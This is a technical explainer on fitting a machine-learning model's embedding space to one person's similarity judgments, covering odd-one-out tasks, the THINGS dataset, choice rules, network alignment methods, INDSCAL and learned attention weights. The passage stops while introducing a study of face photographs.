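# Personalising a model's embedding space to one person's similarity judgments

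## Similarity judgments, embeddings and the odd-one-out task

Personalising an embedding space means adjusting a machine-learning model's notion of similarity to fit one person's judgments. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents an item, such as a photograph or a word. The embeddings of all the items form an embedding space, in which items with similar lists count as alike. The space has a single measure of how alike a tomato and a fire engine are, but people judge this differently. Personalising the space is an attempt to match one person's sense of which items belong together while keeping what the model has learned about them.

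Psychologists have used multidimensional scaling since the 1960s. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a method that turns people's similarity judgments into positions in a space with few dimensions, where similar things lie close together. With a neural network, researchers instead start from the positions the network produces and then check them against people's judgments.

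### Reading similarity from an embedding

A toy embedding space might have two dimensions, "vehicle" and "red". A fire engine is both, so its embedding is (1,1). A tomato is (0,1) and a white van is (1,0). Real embeddings have dozens or thousands of numbers, and in most neural networks the individual numbers have no such names, but the arithmetic is the same.

There are three common ways to get a similarity out of two lists. The dot product multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

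$$x_i \cdot x_j = \sum_f x_{if}\,x_{jf}$$

The dot product for the fire engine and the tomato is 1×0 + 1×1 = 1. It is also 1 for the fire engine and the van, and 0 for the tomato and the van. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their direction matters. In the same order, it gives 0.71, 0.71 and 0. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two points, and a smaller distance means higher similarity. Here the distances are 1, 1 and 1.41.

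By all three measures, the tomato and the van are the least similar pair, but the measures can give different answers for other embeddings. Suppose the fire engine is so red and so much a vehicle that its embedding is (2,2). Its dot product with each of the other two doubles, while its cosine with them stays at 0.71. Its Euclidean distance from each grows to 2.24, which is more than the 1.41 between the tomato and the van, so by that measure the tomato and the van are now the most similar pair. The choice of measure is therefore part of the model, and a result obtained with one measure may not hold for another.

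Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, compared dot products and Euclidean distances on the same human choices. The two performed similarly, with distances slightly worse overall, and the dot product became the usual choice in this line of work. Researchers also apply it to neural networks. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compares a vision network with people. It uses the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as each image's embedding, computes the dot product for every pair in a set of three images, and counts the pair with the largest value as the network's answer. The study generated 20 million such answers, far more than any one person could give, so personalising an embedding space to one person has to work with far fewer.

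### Three items and a choice

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two, which marks the remaining pair as the most similar. The largest collection of such choices uses THINGS, a set of photographs covering 1,854 kinds of object. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023, *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*) showed online workers three of the photographs side by side and asked them to click on the odd one. They told people to attend to the object but let them decide whether to compare by colour, use, size or kind, which makes the answers interesting for personalisation.

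The third item matters because it provides the context for comparing the other two. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a tomato and milk belong together as food when the third item is a table. If the third item is wine, the milk may well go with the wine because both are drinks. A tomato shown with a lipstick and a rock could go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown. Researchers can estimate a pair's general similarity by showing it with many randomly chosen third items and averaging over these contexts. They can also use only one kind of third item, such as animals, to measure similarity within that context.

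A closely related task fixes one of the three items as a reference and asks which of the other two is more like it. With a tomato as the reference, people judge whether the fire engine or the van is closer to the tomato, but they don't compare the fire engine with the van. An odd-one-out choice compares all three pairs and picks the most similar one. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) speculate in *VICE* that a reference may also steer people towards its most prominent feature, so that they simply ask which candidate has more of it, whereas without a reference it is hard to find one feature that settles all three pairs. This possibility is a reason to be cautious about applying a person's weights from one task to the other, because a weight on redness estimated with tomatoes as the reference might reflect the tomatoes more than the person.

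People can also judge similarity by arranging items on a screen, placing two items further apart the more dissimilar they seem. Verheyen, White and Storms compare this spatial arrangement method with ordinary ratings in *A Comparison of the Spatial Arrangement Method and the Total-Set Pairwise Rating*. A single arrangement of 20 items yields 190 distances in a few minutes, but someone who cares about colour, kind and size at once has only two dimensions in which to show all three. One remedy is to repeat the task with varying sets of items until the person's arrangements reach a preset level of consistency, as *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour* did with pictures in a circular arena.

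The oldest alternative is to ask people to rate similarity on a scale, for instance from 1 to 9. But one person's 7 may be another's 5, so a personal model fitted to such ratings could end up describing how someone uses the scale. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) points out that odd-one-out choices avoid this problem, and that people can make them even if they can't say how similar two things seem.

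Measured similarity depends partly on the task. Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues (2025), in *What does perceived similarity measure?*, compared eight of these tasks with 100 online participants per task. For photographs of natural objects, tasks based on response times mainly captured visual features and sorting tasks mainly captured meaning, while choice tasks, including the odd-one-out task, captured both. The differences between tasks were smaller for abstract stimuli. A personal space fitted to odd-one-out choices therefore describes how someone judges similarity in that kind of task. A separate test is needed to show whether it also describes how they would sort the same pictures into piles.

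### The choice rule

To connect embeddings with choices, researchers need a rule that turns similarities into probabilities. The standard one, which Zheng and colleagues introduced for this task, gives the probability that k is the odd one out among i, j and k as

$$P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(i,j))}{\exp(\text{sim}(i,j)) + \exp(\text{sim}(i,k)) + \exp(\text{sim}(j,k))}$$

The numerator contains the similarity of the two items not chosen as the odd one out. The exponential makes every term positive, and the denominator makes the three probabilities add up to one. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) still uses this formula, with the dot product as the similarity. For the toy space, the formula gives the following.

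| Odd one out | Remaining pair | Dot product | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white van | fire engine, tomato | 1 | 2.72 | 0.42 |
| tomato | fire engine, white van | 1 | 2.72 | 0.42 |
| fire engine | tomato, white van | 0 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

The fire engine is red like the tomato and a vehicle like the van, so it is rarely the odd one out. The rule produces a tie between the tomato and the van because the toy space gives equal weight to being red and being a vehicle.

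Under this rule, only differences between similarities count, and larger differences make choices more predictable. If every number in the toy space doubles, the dot products become 4, 4 and 0, and the fire engine's chance of being the odd one falls from 0.16 to below 0.01. Zheng and colleagues left the lengths of their vectors free to allow such near-certain choices, since some pairs are so alike that practically everyone groups them whatever the third item is. Cosine similarity could not produce such high probabilities without an extra multiplier. When all entries are zero or positive, cosines lie between 0 and 1, so the highest probability the rule can produce is 0.58.

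The other property is that sim(i,j) does not depend on the third item, k, which matters only because it forms competing pairs with i and j. This is enough for the tomato, the milk and the wine, because the milk can be more similar to the wine than to the tomato. But the formula has no term for a third item that changes which features a person attends to, such as a rock that makes someone start thinking about projectiles. The fit has to absorb that effect somewhere else or treat it as noise.

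A person who groups these objects by kind keeps the two vehicles together and rejects the tomato, while one who groups them by colour keeps the two red things and rejects the van. If half of a population always grouped by kind and the other half always by colour, the data for a pooled model, meaning one fitted to many people's judgments together, would show an even split between tomato and van. The split would be the same if everyone chose between the two at random. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not separate these cases, since its randomness covers both a person's inconsistency and the differences between people.

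A pooled model loses information that a personal one could use only if people differ from one another steadily, rather than each wavering between answers. The evidence points to a good deal of steady difference. Hebart and colleagues found that people who saw the same THINGS triplet twice gave the same answer about 86% of the time, while different people agreed with the majority answer about 68% of the time. Memory may have raised the first figure, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from a fixed-reference task with 4,800 image comparisons and 40 answers to each. Its analysis shows that differences in how people perceive similarity may be enough to explain the answers, without assuming that some comparisons are inherently harder than others.

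One way to remove the ambiguity is to name the aspect people should judge by. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) collects odd-one-out choices for stated aspects, such as lighting, background or the pose of an object. Told to judge by colour, nearly anyone would pick the white van as the odd one out. This suits a user who can say which aspect they have in mind. Personalisation is for questions that don't name an aspect, where the person's own mixture of aspects has to be inferred from their choices.

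### Why one person's choices cannot build a space

For any large set of items, one person cannot make enough odd-one-out choices to build that person's space directly. There are about 1.06 billion different triplets of 1,854 objects. The THINGS data contain 4.7 million usable choices, under half a percent of that total, from 12,340 people. This is an average of about 380 choices each, though people worked in batches of 20 and stopped when they liked.

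With 380 random triplets, a person would see only about 850 of the 1,854 objects, so their choices would provide no direct data on more than half of them. They would compare at most 1,140 of the 1.7 million possible pairs. Each choice among three options gives at most 1.6 bits of information, so all 380 give at most about 600 bits, the equivalent of 600 yes-or-no answers. The space that Hebart and colleagues fitted to the full data has 66 dimensions, so it uses more than 122,000 numbers to describe the 1,854 objects.

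Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues derived how many choices are sufficient to guarantee that a space will do about as well on new triplets as on those used to fit it. For m items and d dimensions, if each entry can take one of k+1 values, the number is

$$n \geq \frac{m\,d\,\log(k+1) + \log(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

Here ε is the tolerated gap between the two error rates and δ is the risk that the guarantee fails. With the settings they suggest (k = 4, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.001), even a two-dimensional space for the THINGS objects requires about 300,000 choices. The bound is cautious, since it requires over 7 million choices for 49 dimensions and Zheng and colleagues obtained a good 49-dimensional space from 1.45 million. But experiments also show that it is difficult to learn a space from few choices. When Muttenthaler and colleagues refitted the 2019 method on 5% of its training data, about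 70,000 choices, it predicted only slightly better than guessing. Their own method, which makes better-suited assumptions about what embeddings look like, did much better on the same amount of data, but 70,000 choices is still more than 180 times what the average contributor gave.

Small sets of items need fewer judgments. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), participants each made 200 fixed-reference judgments about 30 items. Together, the 3,600 judgments gave a three-dimensional space that predicted 75% of held-out judgments, which was as often as participants agreed with one another. By the study's own estimate, 3,600 was about ten times the minimum needed, which suggests that a few hundred judgments, a long session for one person, might be enough for 30 items. But the number needed rises quickly as the set grows. *Hierarchical organization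 of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations* used 45 objects, which form 14,190 possible triplets, and gave each participant a different 330 of them. A space built only from judgments about 30 items also provides no position for a new item.

Researchers have usually dealt with the shortage by pooling judgments from many people. A small fraction of the triplets can determine the space if objects differ along far fewer dimensions than there are objects, an assumption that *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the THINGS work, calls a gambit. Pooling also assumes that everyone shares roughly one representation. Some studies build this second assumption in from the start. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), which compares language models with 1,322 raters on a fixed-reference task, takes the majority vote on each triplet as the human answer and so discards minority judgments.

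Personalisation starts from a pooled or network-made space that is the same for everyone and uses one person's choices only to adjust it. In the simplest version, the choices set one weight per dimension, so 380 choices have to determine 66 numbers instead of 122,000. Its usefulness depends on whether the adjusted space predicts the person's held-out choices better than the pooled model does. Good predictions don't guarantee that a weight means what its name suggests, because a large weight on "red" might show that the person cares about colour, or only that most of the red things they saw were fire engines, which are also alike in other ways.

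## The shared embedding space that is adapted

A personal fit can only use distinctions that the shared space already contains. In the toy space, a strawberry has the same embedding as a tomato, (0,1), because both are red and neither is a vehicle. Someone who groups food by sweetness would separate the two, but no weights on "vehicle" and "red" can do so. A matrix can't either, since multiplying identical embeddings by the same matrix gives identical results. Collecting more choices from the person doesn't remove this limit.

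Researchers can start from a trained network's unmodified embedding, a network embedding already adjusted to many people's judgments, or a short list of nameable dimensions estimated from choices.

| Shared space | Numbers per item | Do the numbers have names? | Does it cover new items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw network embedding | hundreds to thousands, such as 768 or 4,096 | no | yes |
| Network embedding fitted to pooled judgments | usually as many as the raw embedding | no | yes |
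| Dimensions learned from choices | 49 or 66 for the THINGS objects | mostly | only with a separate prediction step |

### Raw network embeddings

An image network processes a photograph in a series of layers, and researchers usually take the numbers from one of the last layers as the embedding. For the THINGS photographs, *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that late layers matched people better than early ones. The best layer may depend on the items, because *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found the best match in the last layer of convolutional networks, an older design, but in the middle layers of transformers trained on images and text. Any layer can provide an embedding for a new photograph, so a personal fit also applies to pictures that nobody has judged.

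Without adjustment, these embeddings predict odd-one-out choices only moderately well. Guessing gets 33% of the THINGS choices right, and a model that gives everyone the same answer can get at most about 67% right, a limit called the majority ceiling. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, measured 53% for one version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and 47% for a larger version. Across the networks in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, accuracy at predicting people's choices had a correlation of only 0.10 with accuracy at naming the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

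In an example from *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), most people pick the starfish as the odd one out among a fox, a starfish and a cat. In the embeddings of most vision models, the cat is the odd one out, because background colour and texture strongly affect similarity.

A low score can mean that the embedding lacks the distinctions people use, or that it contains them but gives them too little weight. A linear fit can repair only the second problem. The larger version of CLIP seems to have this second problem, because it starts six points behind the smaller one but both reach 60% once researchers fit a linear transformation to people's choices. Other networks lack some of the distinctions. *Human alignment of neural network representations* sorted triplets by the dimension that best explained why two of the objects belonged together. Food and animals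 were easy to recover from the embeddings, while sports equipment and royal objects were harder, especially for networks trained only on ImageNet. Such a network would be a poor starting point for someone who groups things by sport.

The other difficulty is that the individual numbers in an embedding have no fixed meaning. Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, note that a classifier's final step multiplies the embedding by a matrix. If the embedding were rotated and the matrix adjusted to match, the classifier's output would stay the same, so training does not tie redness to one particular number. Rotating the toy space by 45 degrees shows why this matters for personal weights.

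| Item | Vehicle | Red | First rotated number | Second rotated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire engine | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| tomato | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| white van | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The dot products are unchanged, so both versions make the same predictions for people in general. Suppose one person's weights on the rotated numbers are $w_1$ and $w_2$. The weighted similarity of the fire engine and the tomato is $1.41 \times 0.71 \times w_1 = w_1$, and that of the fire engine and the van is also $w_1$. The tomato and the van are equally similar to the fire engine whatever the weights, so the model can't distinguish a person who sorts by colour from one who sorts by kind. In the original version, a larger weight on "red" is enough to represent the person who sorts by colour. A personal transformation can mix dimensions and so undo the rotation, but it has many more numbers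 to fit.

### Linear maps fitted to pooled judgments

The first large attempt to correct a network's similarities kept its numbers and gave each one a weight. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, modelled the similarity of images i and j as

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k\, f_{ik}\, f_{jk}$$

where $f_{ik}$ is the k-th number in the embedding of image i. They used six sets of 120 photographs and collected ratings from 0 to 10 for all 7,140 pairs within each set. More than 1,200 online workers took part, and the fit used the average of ten ratings per pair. The best network, an image classifier called VGG, has 4,096 numbers per image and so needs 4,096 weights. To avoid overfitting, Peterson and colleagues added a penalty on large weights.

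For animals, the raw embedding explained 58% of the variance in the averaged ratings. The weighted embedding explained 84% for pairs left out of the fit, but the photographs in those pairs had appeared in other pairs used for fitting. It explained 74% for entirely new photographs. For furniture, the three figures were 19%, 67% and 35%, so about two-thirds of the improvement disappeared with new photographs.

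The weights were also specific to their category. Weights fitted to fruit explained only 14% of the variance for animals, far less than the unweighted embedding did. When Peterson and colleagues fitted one set of weights to five categories and tested it on the sixth, the weights explained between 53% and 63% of the variance. Weights fitted to one person's judgments are likely to have the same problem. If the person has only judged fruit, the weights may make the space worse for everything else.

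Attarian and colleagues replaced the weights with a full matrix. They used 112,784 comparisons of the form "this candidate is more like the reference than that one", from a fixed-reference task with 208 photographs of birds. VGG's raw embedding predicted 67.8% of held-out comparisons, the 2018 weighting method 78.0%, and the best matrix 90.3%. The matrix did as well after they reduced the embedding from 4,096 numbers to 2,048 by keeping only the directions along which embeddings of birds vary most. It then had 4.2 million entries, more than forty times the roughly 90,000 comparisons used to fit it.

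This does not show that a large matrix can be fitted to a few hundred choices. The comparisons overlap a good deal, because each trial in which a participant picked two of eight candidates produced 12 comparisons. The held-out comparisons also involved photographs already used in fitting. Accuracy fell on new photographs, although the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

The 90.3% also came from an asymmetric matrix, in which A can be more similar to B than B is to A. People may well judge this way when one item serves as the reference. In Attarian and colleagues' example, someone might find North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea. The odd-one-out rule takes only one similarity for each pair, so it cannot use this asymmetry. A linear transformation followed by a dot product did better than weights alone but worse than the asymmetric matrix.

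*Human alignment of neural network representations* fitted a linear transformation to the odd-one-out choices in the THINGS data. It used a stricter test, dividing the objects into two groups so that none of the three objects in a test triplet had been used for fitting. The best networks reached between 60% and 61.5% accuracy. Transformations fitted to THINGS choices also helped on another task, in which 20 people arranged 118 photographs on a screen. For the larger version of CLIP, the transformation raised the rank correlation with these arrangements from 0.36 to 0.73.

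But a transformation fitted only to these choices can damage everything that the choices don't test. Random THINGS triplets compare things like a cat, a table and a candelabra, and say almost nothing about how two breeds of dog differ. The fit can therefore move breeds together or apart at no cost. Muttenthaler and colleagues addressed this in 2023 by choosing the matrix W (together with a constant shift) that minimises

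$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{choices}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,\lVert W - cI\rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{choices}}$ is large when the model gives people's actual choices a low probability. $L_{\text{local}}$ is large when images have different close neighbours than before. The last term pulls W towards $cI$, where c is the average of W's diagonal entries. Multiplying by $cI$ only rescales the original space. The constants α and λ set how much each part counts.

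Of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, only 12.2% kept their nearest neighbour after a plain transformation. Adding the pull towards the original space raised this to 73.7%, and adding the local term as well raised it to 76.3%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from staying close to the original space. Shrinkage applies the same idea when the data come from one person.

The protection hardly reduced accuracy at predicting choices. For the larger version of CLIP, both the plain and the protected transformation reached 60%. When the network had to learn new categories from five examples each, the plain transformation lowered its average accuracy from 68% to 48%, while the protected one raised it to 70%. A birdwatcher who judges similarity by small differences between warblers needs a shared space that preserves those differences.

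### Retraining whole networks

By 2025, researchers were using a linear transformation as a step towards retraining whole networks. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, started from SigLIP-So400m, an image-and-text network with 1,152 numbers per image. A transformation fitted to the THINGS choices raised its accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%, with a ceiling of 66.7%. They then used the adjusted network as a "teacher" for other networks. They grouped the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters, drew triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and had the teacher compute the probability of each answer for ten million triplets. They trained the other networks to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original settings. THINGS has too few images to train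 the networks on directly. Lampinen and Greff explain that powerful networks trained that way immediately overfit and forget much of what they could do before.

Muttenthaler and colleagues ran a new odd-one-out experiment with 473 people, in which some triplets contained three quite different kinds of thing. On these triplets, the original networks gave the majority's answer 36% to 57% of the time, and the retrained networks 66% to 69%. A participant agreed with the majority of the other participants only 62% of the time.

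This doesn't mean the networks predict an individual better than other people could. The score rewards agreement with the majority, so a person who always judges by colour lowers the human figure whenever most people judge by kind, even if that person's answers are perfectly consistent.

Pooling also hides such people in the training data. The teacher learned from probabilities that VICE had estimated from everyone's choices. Like the even split between tomato and van, these probabilities show how much people disagree but not who chose which option. Muttenthaler and colleagues list systematic differences between people and the effect of context on similarity among the limitations of their 2025 work.

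The training data for DreamSim, a 2023 model of image similarity, excludes disagreement more thoroughly. It consists of fixed-reference choices about computer-generated images, and includes only the triplets on which all the raters agreed. A personal version of DreamSim therefore has to recover individual differences from a space trained without them.

Fitting a space to pooled judgments may make it worse for some people. In one of the original networks of the 2025 work, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After retraining, they lay close to other animals. This suits most people, but someone who chooses photographs to match the colours of a room might do better with the original network. A personal transformation could in principle reverse a linear adjustment, unless the adjustment had flattened a direction completely. But a few hundred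 choices may not be enough to find the reversal, and weights alone generally can't produce it. These experiments all fitted pooled judgments, so they don't show how many people would be better off with the raw embedding.

### Nameable dimensions

The method of Zheng and colleagues builds a space from choices alone, without a network. It gives every object a list of adjustable numbers and looks for the values that minimise

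$$-\sum_t \log P(\text{choice } t) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_f x_{if}, \qquad x_{if} \geq 0$$

The first part is small when the choice rule gives the observed choices a high probability. The second part adds a penalty for every positive entry, and no entry may be negative. A dimension therefore remains only if it reduces the first part by more than its entries add to the second. For the THINGS objects, 49 dimensions remained.

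These restrictions largely solve the rotation problem. The rotated toy space has a negative entry, so the method would not allow it. Each dimension can only add to similarity, and most objects have a value near zero on it, so it tends to pick out things with something in common, such as food, animals or vehicles, and people can name it. The names are interpretations, but they aren't arbitrary. When online workers rated new images on the 49 dimensions, similarities computed from their ratings correlated at 0.80 and 0.84 with separately measured similarities, for two sets of 48 images. A personal fit in such a space needs 49 weights, which a person can interpret.

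The drawback is that the space is a table of 1,854 entries. VICE, the later method of this type, predicts about 64% of THINGS choices, slightly more than the best transformed networks, but it has no numbers for an object outside the table. Researchers can fill the gap with a regression that predicts each dimension from a network's embedding z:

$$\hat{x}_f = a_f + \sum_k B_{fk}\, z_k$$

The network embeds a new photograph, the regression predicts 49 dimension values from that embedding, and the person's weights are applied to those values. *Human alignment of neural network representations* tested such a regression on the VICE dimensions. For most networks, the regression explained more than 70% of the variance in the leading dimensions, and less in the minor ones. Networks that did well with this regression also did well with a linear transformation fitted directly to choices (correlation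 0.98), so the two approaches probably draw on the same information. Using named dimensions therefore loses little, but the predicted values lack any information that is missing from the network's embedding.

The predicted dimensions also work much better for broad collections than for narrow ones. For new images from many categories, similarities computed from them have reached a correlation of 0.90 with people's judgments. Within a single category, such as animals or furniture, the best single network reached only 0.54, and the raw embeddings did better in most comparisons. The 49 dimensions come from triplets that mostly compare very different things, so two chairs get nearly the same numbers, and weights on these dimensions can't express a person's views about which chairs are alike.

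If half of the participants judge by colour and half by kind, pooling their judgments keeps both dimensions but loses the information about who used which. Personal weights can restore it. But if one participant in a thousand groups objects by country of origin, that dimension improves the prediction of very few choices, so the penalty removes it and no weight can bring it back for that participant.

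The choice of starting space also affects how to judge a personal fit. The transformation of SigLIP-So400m added more than 17 percentage points without using who made which choice. A personal model that starts from the raw embedding could improve considerably in the same way, just by learning that lizards go with other animals. The individual gain, which is the improvement over a pooled model, excludes this shared part. Starting from a pooled space also makes better use of a person's time, because the model can use their few hundred choices to learn what is particular to them instead of what nearly everyone shares.

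## Reweighting dimensions for one person

The simplest personal model keeps the shared space and gives the person one non-negative weight per dimension. It multiplies each entry of an item's embedding by the person's weight for that dimension and then takes dot products as before:

$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \sum_f (w_f\,x_{if})(w_f\,x_{jf}) = \sum_f w_f^2\,x_{if}\,x_{jf}$$

The weight appears twice because it multiplies both items' values on the dimension. The dimension's effective weight, the factor by which it counts in the similarity, is therefore w². A weight of 2 makes a dimension count four times as much, and a weight of 0.5 makes it count a quarter as much. If every weight is 1, the similarities are the same as in the shared space.

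Suppose someone sorts the toy objects mainly by kind and has weights of 1.41 for "vehicle" and 0.71 for "red". The effective weights are then 2 and 0.5, and the choice rule gives the following.

| Odd one out | Remaining pair | Shared similarity | Shared probability | Personal similarity | Personal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| white van | fire engine, tomato | 1 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
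| tomato | fire engine, white van | 1 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.74 |
| fire engine | tomato, white van | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.10 |

The personal weights break the shared space's tie between the tomato and the van, and they also determine how predictable the person is. If both effective weights double, to 4 and 1, the tomato's probability rises to 0.94, although "vehicle" still counts four times as much as "red". If both halve instead, to 1 and 0.25, it falls to 0.54. Someone with large weights on everything is therefore a consistent judge, and someone who often answers at random gets small weights. The ratios between a person's weights show what matters to that person better than the weights themselves do.

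### How a choice changes the weights

To fit the weights, researchers look for the values that give the person's actual choices the highest probability. They usually start from some neutral setting and adjust the weights in small steps. If the person keeps i and j together and rejects the third item, the choice pushes the effective weight $a_f = w_f^2$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial a_f} = x_{if}\,x_{jf} - \sum_{(p,q)} P(p,q)\,x_{pf}\,x_{qf}$$

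Here P(p,q) is the model's probability that the person keeps p and q together, and the sum covers all three pairs. The weight on a dimension grows if the chosen pair has more of that dimension in common than the average for the three pairs, where more likely pairs count more towards the average.

Suppose the person in the example rejects the van, a choice to which the model gave a probability of 0.16. The remaining two items, the fire engine and the tomato, are both red but not both vehicles. The push on "red" is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, and the push on "vehicle" is 0 − 0.74 = −0.74. With a step size of 0.5, the effective weight of "red" rises from 0.5 to 0.92 and that of "vehicle" falls from 2 to 1.63. The model would now give the same choice a probability of 0.29.

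If the person had rejected the tomato, as the model predicted, the weights would have moved only to 2.13 for "vehicle" and 0.42 for "red". Surprising choices change the weights most, so an accidental click can distort them more than an ordinary answer improves them. A choice has no effect on a dimension that is absent from at least two of the three items, because no pair shares it, so no number of judgments about furniture will show how much someone cares about vehicles.

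Programs often adjust w instead of w², which multiplies the gradient by 2w. A weight that reaches exactly zero therefore stays there, even if the person's later choices clearly depend on that dimension.

### What differences between people add

According to a commentary from the Psychometric Society, C. B. Horan submitted the formula to a journal in 1964 but died before finishing his doctorate, and his supervisor saw the paper through to publication in 1969. The model became known as INDSCAL, short for individual differences scaling, after Carroll and Chang published a method for estimating it in 1970.

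At the time, researchers with a table of similarities from each person usually collapsed the tables into one, as Heiser (2016) recalls in his slides on the 1970 paper. Others had looked for a few typical "points of view" among the participants and built a separate space for each. Carroll and Chang objected that this made no assumption about what the spaces had in common. They proposed one set of dimensions for everyone, with the distance between items j and k for person i given by

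$$d_{jk}^{(i)} = \sqrt{\sum_f w_{if}\,(x_{jf} - x_{kf})^2}$$

The weight appears only once here, so INDSCAL's $w$ is already the effective weight, and a person's space stretches each dimension by the square root of $w$. A weight of zero means the person ignores the dimension. Converting these distances to dot products gives $\sum_f w_{if}\,x_{jf}\,x_{kf}$, which is the formula at the start of this section in different notation.

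Carroll and Chang had to estimate the dimensions and the weights together. This is difficult because the unknown positions x appear twice in each product, so they treated the two appearances as separate lists of unknowns. Ordinary linear regression can then estimate any one of the three lists (the weights and the two lists of positions) while the other two are held fixed, and the procedure cycles through the lists until the estimates stop changing. Since j is as similar to k as k is to j, the two lists of positions should come out the same.

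Carroll and Chang considered it a major strength of INDSCAL that it fixes the orientation of the axes. In ordinary multidimensional scaling, the axes are arbitrary because rotating the whole space doesn't change any distance. Suppose two judges share the toy space, one with effective weights of 2 for "vehicle" and 0.5 for "red", and the other with the reverse. The first finds the fire engine more like the van, and the second finds it more like the tomato. Weights on the rotated axes of the earlier example can't reproduce either person's judgments. Fixing the orientation depends on such differences between people, because if all the judges weighted the two dimensions in the same proportion, one could rescale and rotate the axes without any loss of fit.

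But this argument assumes that people differ by stretching the same axes. If they differ in some other way, the method still returns the axes that fit best, but these may have no psychological meaning. Harshman also points out in *PARAFAC2* that the model can only describe items by perceptual dimensions at right angles to each other. The model may not suit people who see size and weight as partly the same thing.

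INDSCAL estimates its axes from many people at once, whereas a personal fit usually starts from a space whose axes are already fixed. One person's choices can only stretch or shrink these axes, so the weights are meaningful only if the axes were already meaningful.

### Weights as attention

Psychologists who study categorisation use similar weights and interpret them as attention. In Nosofsky's Generalized Context Model, a person puts a new item in the category whose remembered members it most resembles. A common version of the model computes similarity as

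$$s_{ij} = \exp\Big(-c\sum_f w_f\,|x_{if} - x_{jf}|\Big), \qquad \sum_f w_f = 1$$

The weights add up to one, so more attention to colour means less attention to everything else. A separate number, c, sets how sharply similarity falls with distance. This separates what the person attends to from how predictable the person is, two things that the weights in the odd-one-out model mix together.

People's attention weights depend on what they are doing. Braunlich and Love (2018), in *Occipitotemporal Representations Reflect Individual Differences in Conceptual Knowledge*, reanalysed an experiment in which people learned three rules for sorting the same pictures of insects. The simplest rule required looking at only one feature, such as whether the legs were thick or thin, while the hardest required all three features that varied. For each of the 21 people in the analysis, a related model of category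 learning gave different weights for each rule. People's weights may be steadier in the odd-one-out task, where no rule or feedback guides them, but a person's weights in one task are not necessarily a lasting trait.

Braunlich and Love also found some evidence that such weights reflect more than the choices used to fit them. In another experiment, 20 people had learned to sort figures that varied in size, shape, colour and position. The more weight a person's choices implied for a feature, the more accurately a classifier could read that feature from activity in the person's occipitotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. But the experimenters had made different features informative for different people, so some of the differences in attention came from the training. The result supports stretching as a description of what attention does, but it is weaker evidence that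 people bring stable weights of their own to new pictures.

### Learning weights from comparisons

INDSCAL needs a full table of similarities from each person, which is impractical for large sets of items. *Learning a Distance Metric from Relative Comparisons* (Schultz and Joachims, 2003) showed how to learn weights from statements of the form "A is closer to B than A is to C". An odd-one-out choice contains two such statements. Someone who picks the tomato as the odd one out from a fire engine, a van and a tomato has judged the fire engine closer to the van than to the tomato, and the van closer to the fire engine than to the tomato.

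Schultz and Joachims used weighted squared distances, $d^2(i,j) = \sum_f a_f (x_{if} - x_{jf})^2$, and looked for the non-negative weights that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_f a_f^2 + C\sum_t \xi_t \quad\text{subject to}\quad d^2(i,k) - d^2(i,j) \geq 1 - \xi_t, \quad \xi_t \geq 0$$

In each comparison t, the person judged i closer to j than to k, and this should hold by a margin of at least 1. The number $\xi_t$ is any shortfall from that margin, and the constant C sets how much shortfalls count relative to keeping the weights small. The problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. A comparison stops influencing the weights once it holds by the full margin, whereas under the choice rule even a well-predicted choice still influences them slightly.

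They tested the method on 4,183 university web pages, each represented by 63,949 numbers that recorded which words it contained. They learned three notions of similarity from these pages. The first treated pages from the same university as alike, and the second did the same for pages on the same topic. The third kept the second's rule and added that staff pages should be closer to student pages than to pages on other topics. The learned weights satisfied 98%, 75% and 80% of the comparisons on pages left out of the fit, compared with 81%, 62% and 63% for the best unlearned distance.

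The shared space evidently contained several notions of similarity, and weights alone could bring out each of them. Most pages named their university, which helped. But the comparisons came from rules applied to labelled pages, so they had none of the inconsistency of human answers. Accuracy on the last notion levelled off only after about 150,000 comparisons, far more than one person could make.

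### Personal weights on network embeddings

Researchers can also put personal weights on the dimensions of a neural network's embedding. Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) did this with faces in *A View From Somewhere*. They collected 638,180 odd-one-out choices about 4,921 photographs from 1,645 online workers, an average of about 390 each, and recorded who made each choice. They asked the workers to ignore pose, expression, lighting and accessories.

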